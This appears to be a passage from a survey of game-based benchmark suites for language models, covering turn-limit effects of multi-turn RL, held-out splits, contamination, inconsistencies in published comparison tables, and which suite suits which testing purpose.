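Multi-turn training may improve some parts of a model's play more than others. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They allowed up to 70 turns in training, then tested the model with tighter limits. The table gives the percentage of boards solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column shows results when the turn limit also varied during training.

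| Share of the 70 turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | PPO | GRPO, varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| 50% | 49.1 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| 75% | 58.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 73.5 |

With all 70 turns, GRPO training added 10.8 points, but with a quarter of the turns, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. The model trained with PPO, by contrast, did better than the untrained one at every limit. On a coding task, however, all three training methods that Zhu and colleagues tried made the model do worse at the tightest limit.

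To find out why, the researchers put the trained and untrained models in the same positions and calculated the exact value of their moves. They found that GRPO training had taught the model to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. In FrozenLake, the trained model chose a better move than the untrained model in only 42.8% of positions. When the researchers first inserted a wrong move, the trained model did better in 65.7% of positions and won 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model.

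Wang and Ammanabrolu similarly found that success in TextWorld depended on the number of turns allowed. In games with a four-step solution, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six steps and 88% with a limit of 16.

A simple remedy is to vary the turn limit during training. Zhu and colleagues chose the limit at random for each group of attempts, told the model how many turns it had left and gave no reward for unfinished games. Together, these changes raised GRPO's score at the tightest limit by 8.9 points without lowering its score at the full limit.

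A benchmark with a generous limit can therefore make training look more effective than it would in a game where mistakes are permanent. Testers should run trained models at several limits, including one not much longer than the shortest solution.

### What to hold out after training

Testers have to keep something out of training to distinguish reasoning from practice, and what they keep out determines what they can conclude from the score.

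Holding out seeds tests whether the model can play new instances of a game it knows. Anyone who trains on KORGym's single-turn games, for example, needs to exclude the 50 seeds used for testing. But different seeds can produce the same board. A model that practises on 10,000 random 6×6 Minesweeper boards with three mines will see about 75% of the 7,140 possible layouts. The tester should therefore compare the test boards with the training boards, counting rotations and mirror images as matches.

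Holding out settings from training, such as larger boards or longer quests, is a stricter test. The model that practised on 6×6 Sokoban gained 12.9 points at that size but only 3.1 at 8×8. The tester can also hold out a prompt format, a turn limit or an opponent to check that the model hasn't adapted to just one.

Any broader claim about reasoning requires testing on games that were left out of training entirely. *RLVE*'s 50 test environments are a good example, because none of them was among the 256 used for training. Related games also have to stay on the same side of the split, even if their names differ. KORGym, for instance, has Sokoban and Wordle in both text and image versions, and the second version of either game is not new to a model trained on the first. Tests outside the suite are also necessary, because games by the same builders may share a prompt style and answer format.

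Test games are no longer held out once a model has trained on them. *RLVE*'s final models were trained on all 400 environments, including the 50 from the earlier test, so the researchers had to evaluate them on outside benchmarks. Benchmark builders can prevent this by publishing separate training and test games and keeping some of the test games private. If a company doesn't disclose which games its model trained on, a tester can be sure a game is new to the model only if the game was private or did not yet exist during training.

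## Choosing among the suites

The seven suites were built for different purposes, so the right choice depends on what the tester wants to learn and on whether the suite still works with current models. A company training a model needs a steady supply of puzzles that a program can mark, whereas *GameArena* (Hu, Li et al., 2024) was designed to study how models reason when they question a person.

### The seven suites side by side

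Other researchers have continued to use some of the suites. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five of AgentBench's environments in 2025. SPIRAL trained models on TextArena's games the same year, and in 2026 *Hack-Verifiable Environments* turned some of those games into tests of cheating.

Reasoning Gym is the most widely adopted suite. Version 0.2.0 of NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library of training environments, lets developers use it directly (NVIDIA, *Releases*). The library has since reached version 0.7.0, which can resume large evaluations after an interruption (NVIDIA, *Release Notes*). Apple's *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* covers 94 of Reasoning Gym's tasks in 10 languages, with translations checked by native speakers. The problems are the same in every language, so a tester can see whether a model reasons worse in one than in another.

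The table describes what each suite's own builders released, except in the last column.

| Suite | Games | Turns | Opponents | Difficulty | Reinforcement learning | Images | Scoring | Upkeep and later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicGame | 304 fixed problems in 23 types of task | One | None | Four fixed levels | No | No | Answer and steps must both match | Leaderboard at launch, 2024 |
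| AgentBench | 3 games, 5 computer and web tasks | 5 to 35 on average | A program, in the card game | Fixed | Not at first; five environments since 2025 | No | Success, reward or progress, weighted by 2023 averages | Function-calling edition, 2025 |
| GameArena | 3 conversation games | Many | People | Depends on the person | No | No | Wins and the quality of intermediate guesses | Some of its builders released lmgame-Bench in 2025 |
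| TextArena | 74 text games: 16 solo, 47 for two, 11 for more | Many | Models and people | Depends largely on the opponent | Yes; SPIRAL trained on it | No | TrueSkill rating | Training in 2025, tests of cheating in 2026 |
| Reasoning Gym | 102 generators, 18 of them games | One | None | Parameters | Yes, with results | No | A verifier for each task | NeMo Gym and a version in 10 languages |
| SPIN-Bench | 21 planning domains, 5 games | One for plans, many for games | Solvers and other models | Varies with the task and number of players | No training reported | No | Correct plans, draws, good moves, points, Elo | Website with records of play, 2025 |
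| KORGym | 51 games, 6 of them image versions of others | One or many | Programs, in a few games | Parameters | Built for it, but no training reported | 9 games | Success or points, rescaled between worst and best model | Leaderboard on GitHub, 2025 |

For LogicGame, SPIN-Bench and KORGym, the last column lists only what the builders set up at launch, which doesn't show that anyone still maintains it. Before choosing one of them, a tester should check the dates of the last code change and newest leaderboard entry, then run a few episodes. Old settings can cause trouble with new models. For example, Gui and colleagues limited LogicGame replies to 2,048 tokens, which could cut off a model that reasons at length before answering.

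### The published comparison tables

Papers that introduce a suite often include a table comparing it with earlier ones. In the following three examples, only the new suite has every feature in the table. *KORGym* compares suites by whether they offer multi-turn play, reinforcement learning, controllable difficulty and images. Guertler and colleagues compare TextArena with other benchmarks by whether they offer a Gym-style interface, online evaluation, matches between models and matches against people. Gui and colleagues compare LogicGame with six older reasoning benchmarks on five features.

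Builders add the features they find missing elsewhere and then naturally choose those features as columns, so the pattern doesn't mean that anyone was dishonest. Different columns would change which suite wins. If the columns were step-by-step scoring, human opponents, negotiation and training results in the suite's own paper, KORGym would have no ticks.

#### How many games?

*KORGym* also counts the games in each suite, but it counts different things in different rows.

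| Suite | Count in *KORGym* | What it includes | Other possible counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicGame | 27 | Not explained | 23 types of task, or 31 with the listed variants |
| AgentBench | 8 | Every environment | 3 games |
| GameArena | 3 | Every game | – |
| SPIN-Bench | 6 | Five games, with all planning as a sixth | 5 or 26 |
| TextArena | 70+ | Every game | 57+ at release, 74 when the paper came out |
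| Reasoning Gym | 100+ | Every generator | 18 games |
| KORGym | 51 | Every game, with image versions counted separately | 45 |

SPIN-Bench has the most confusing counts. Guertler and colleagues' table lists 21 single-player environments, three for two players and two for more, but their text gives one, three and two. The 21 are the planning domains that Yao and colleagues describe, such as one about elevators. The three are tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and the two are Hanabi and Diplomacy. The text counts all the planning domains as one environment, which brings the total to six, the number *KORGym* also gives for SPIN-Bench. Both counts are defensible, but the table's total of 26 makes the suite look much larger.

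The suites' game totals can't be compared because the suites have no shared definition of a game. The count of more than 100 games for Reasoning Gym looks wrong, because Stojanovski and colleagues put only 18 of their generators in the games category. The others include algebra and geometry problems. *KORGym* counts its own games about as loosely, including finding the shortest distance between two cities and counting the students who meet certain criteria. Reasoning Gym classes its shortest-path puzzle under graphs.

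The number of games in a suite is also a poor guide to the amount of testing. GameArena and AgentBench each have three games, but GameArena has more than 2,000 recorded sessions, while AgentBench's games account for 120 of its 1,091 test problems.

#### What the ticks leave out

*KORGym*'s comparison table gives LogicGame a cross for controllable difficulty, while the table in the *LogicGame* paper (Gui et al.) gives it a tick for "difficulty levels". Both marks are right, because testers can choose among LogicGame's four levels but can't generate new ones.

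TextArena's tick in the same column is harder to justify. Guertler and colleagues describe difficulty that rises as the opponent improves through self-play, which is quite different from setting a board's size in advance. SPIN-Bench gets a cross, even though Yao and colleagues varied the number of Hanabi players from two to five and used planning tasks of very different sizes, and a tester can do the same.

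Some marks conflict with the text of the same paper. *KORGym* gives TextArena and SPIN-Bench ticks for reinforcement learning, but its introduction argues that their opponents make them less suitable for it. Gui and colleagues give LogicGame a tick for having only one possible solution at each step, but describe their planning problems as "inherently less deterministic". In TextArena's table, GameArena gets a cross for online evaluation, although models play its games live with people. The cross may mean that other researchers can't submit their own models to GameArena, as they can to TextArena.

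Even when a tick in a comparison table is accurate, the feature may apply to only part of the suite. SPIN-Bench has a tick for multi-turn play, but the model answers each of its 1,280 planning tasks in a single reply. KORGym has one for images, but only nine of its 51 games use them.

A tick also can't show whether a feature works. Reasoning Gym has difficulty parameters, but its simple integration problems have two to five terms on the easy setting and three or four on the hard one. If every length in the range is equally likely, the average is 3.5 terms on both. Reasoning Gym, TextArena and KORGym all have a tick for reinforcement learning, but the evidence behind it differs. Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on Reasoning Gym and reported the gains. Guertler and colleagues listed training among their future plans for TextArena, so its tick described what the software should allow,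 and SPIRAL supplied the evidence later. *KORGym* discusses only a model that ByteDance had trained elsewhere.

A number would be more useful in each case. For difficulty, it could be the drop in a model's score between the lowest and highest settings; for reinforcement learning, the number of episodes per hour and the gain on games left out of training; and for images, the share of games that use them.

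Cipolina-Kun and colleagues compare six benchmarks in words, listing the games in each and the skills it tests. This avoids the problem with tick marks, but descriptions also need checking. For example, their abstract mentions opponents that follow simple strategies or were trained by reinforcement learning, but their description of the code lists only random players, people and language models.

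### Which suites still separate the strongest models

The papers on the seven suites contain only old results. The LogicGame and GameArena papers cover models up to 2024, and the TextArena, Reasoning Gym, SPIN-Bench and KORGym papers cover models up to early 2025. AgentBench's original results are from 2023, and its function-calling edition has results for models up to GPT-5. None of these scores shows whether a suite can separate GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2.

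Some suites are more likely than others to remain useful for ranking models as the models improve. A tester can raise the difficulty parameters in Reasoning Gym and KORGym until models begin to fail. TextArena's ratings can separate models as long as one can still beat another. LogicGame and the original AgentBench have fixed problems, so they stop being useful for ranking once models master them.

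The most promising games may be those that were too hard for models in 2025, such as KORGym's Spider Solitaire and Numeric Bricks, because today's models may now range from failure to success on them. A few dozen episodes would be enough to check whether they do.

Newer benchmarks have already separated models by score. In December 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spanned 31 points on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness. The 474 games with hidden answers also separated the models of early 2026.

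### A guide by purpose

#### Following rules without interaction

LogicGame's execution problems are the best starting point because they are scored fairly and a model can't pass by guessing the answer. Its planning problems are less suitable because the scoring can reject a valid solution.

Contamination is the biggest concern. Gui and colleagues made sure none of the problems were on the internet, but then published the whole set, so the problems may be in the training data of any model trained since 2024.

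Reasoning Gym can help check whether a model was trained on LogicGame's published problems. Both suites have tasks called string insertion, string splitting and string synthesis, and Reasoning Gym can generate new problems for them. If a model does much better on LogicGame's problems than on new ones of a similar size, it was probably trained on the published ones.

Testers should also report formatting errors separately. In English, more than half of Llama-3-70B's replies contained no JSON that the program could extract. Its score was 4.6% when those replies were counted as failures and 10.5% when they were excluded.

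#### Gathering information

The 474-game benchmark from *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* is the best suite for this. A program answers the questions, so every model faces the same conditions. The benchmark's main weakness is that it counts formatting errors as failures, so a tester should allow a retry or count those failures separately.

The final score doesn't show whether the model asked good questions, but a measure from GameArena can. After a game of Akinator, the guessing game with up to 20 yes-or-no questions, Hu and colleagues replay the conversation and ask the model to list the objects it considers possible at each point. They then calculate how evenly the next question divides that list:

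disparity ratio = |number of yes objects − number of no objects| / number of objects

Suppose the list has ten animals. "Is it a mammal?" scores 0, the best possible score, if five of them are mammals, while "Is it a giraffe?" scores 0.8 because it fits only one. The model writes the list itself, so it can score well by evenly dividing ten wrong answers. In the games with hidden answers, a program could often list the real possibilities instead, which would make the measure more reliable.

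GameArena is worth the effort if the tester wants to know how models handle people's vague or mistaken answers. Hu and colleagues report that more than 85% of its sessions produced useful data, compared with under 5% of conversations on Chatbot Arena.

#### Playing with and against others

TextArena has the widest choice of social games. Testers can run it on their own machines, which is better than relying on the online rankings, where the opponents keep changing. They can pick a few games of bluffing, persuasion and negotiation, and have every model play the same opponents. They also need to read some of the game records, because a model can win when its opponent accidentally reveals a secret card or role.

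SPIN-Bench adds two games that are hard to replace, Hanabi for cooperation and Diplomacy for negotiation. Yao and colleagues left Diplomacy out of the overall score, saying that few models played it well, so that score does not measure negotiating ability.

They also used a language model to measure six aspects of the negotiations, some of which distinguish models better than others. Every model's messages matched its stated strategy at least 98% of the time, so that measure barely distinguishes them. The share of proposals that other players accepted is more informative, ranging from 37% for GPT-4o to 67% for o1, although a model can raise its share by offering too much.

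#### Training

Reasoning Gym is the easiest choice. It can generate as many problems as a training run needs, and their difficulty can rise as the model improves. Some of its puzzles, such as Rubik's Cube, have many correct solutions, and Stojanovski and colleagues provide a standard interface for checking solutions by program. A model can therefore earn its reward for a correct solution that differs from the stored one.

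The suite's builders acknowledge that it is limited to single-turn text problems, so a model can't learn from it how to use feedback or deal with an opponent. TextArena is a good supplement for games between players. The function-calling version of AgentBench is a better match for work with databases, websites and other tools.

#### Ranking the strongest models

ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness currently gives the clearest separation between models. Part of the gap comes from how well the models take notes, so the ranking doesn't measure reasoning alone. The benchmark is too expensive for most testers to run, but the published scores are free.

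Kaggle Game Arena is a useful supplement to a single-player suite because its models play each other. A model that ranks first in both has shown its strength with and without opponents. If the two rankings disagree, it helps to compare results game by game before deciding which model is better, because a single average would hide the difference.

#### A quick check on a small budget

The cost of running a test depends mostly on how many replies it needs from the model. Liu and colleagues estimate that the full AgentBench test needs about 13,000 replies and its smaller development set about 4,000. In KORGym, a multi-turn game can take up to 2,000 replies (20 episodes of up to 100 turns each), while a single-turn game takes 50.

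Reasoning Gym is the better choice for a small budget because the tester can adjust the difficulty before the main test. One plan is to try ten instances of each of two puzzles at three difficulty settings, which takes 60 replies per model. The tester then picks the setting where the models solve about half and gives every model the same 100 new instances of each puzzle, for a total of 260 replies per model. These 200 new instances are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two models 80% of the time, as long as no more than about a quarter of them are solved by only one of the two models.

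The suite's popularity is now its main drawback as a test. Any developer can train on it, so a high score may reflect practice with the same generators. A multi-turn game from KORGym, limited to ten turns, is an inexpensive supplement because twenty episodes add at most 200 replies. That sample is too small to rank similar models, but it can reveal a model that solves puzzles well but can't use feedback.
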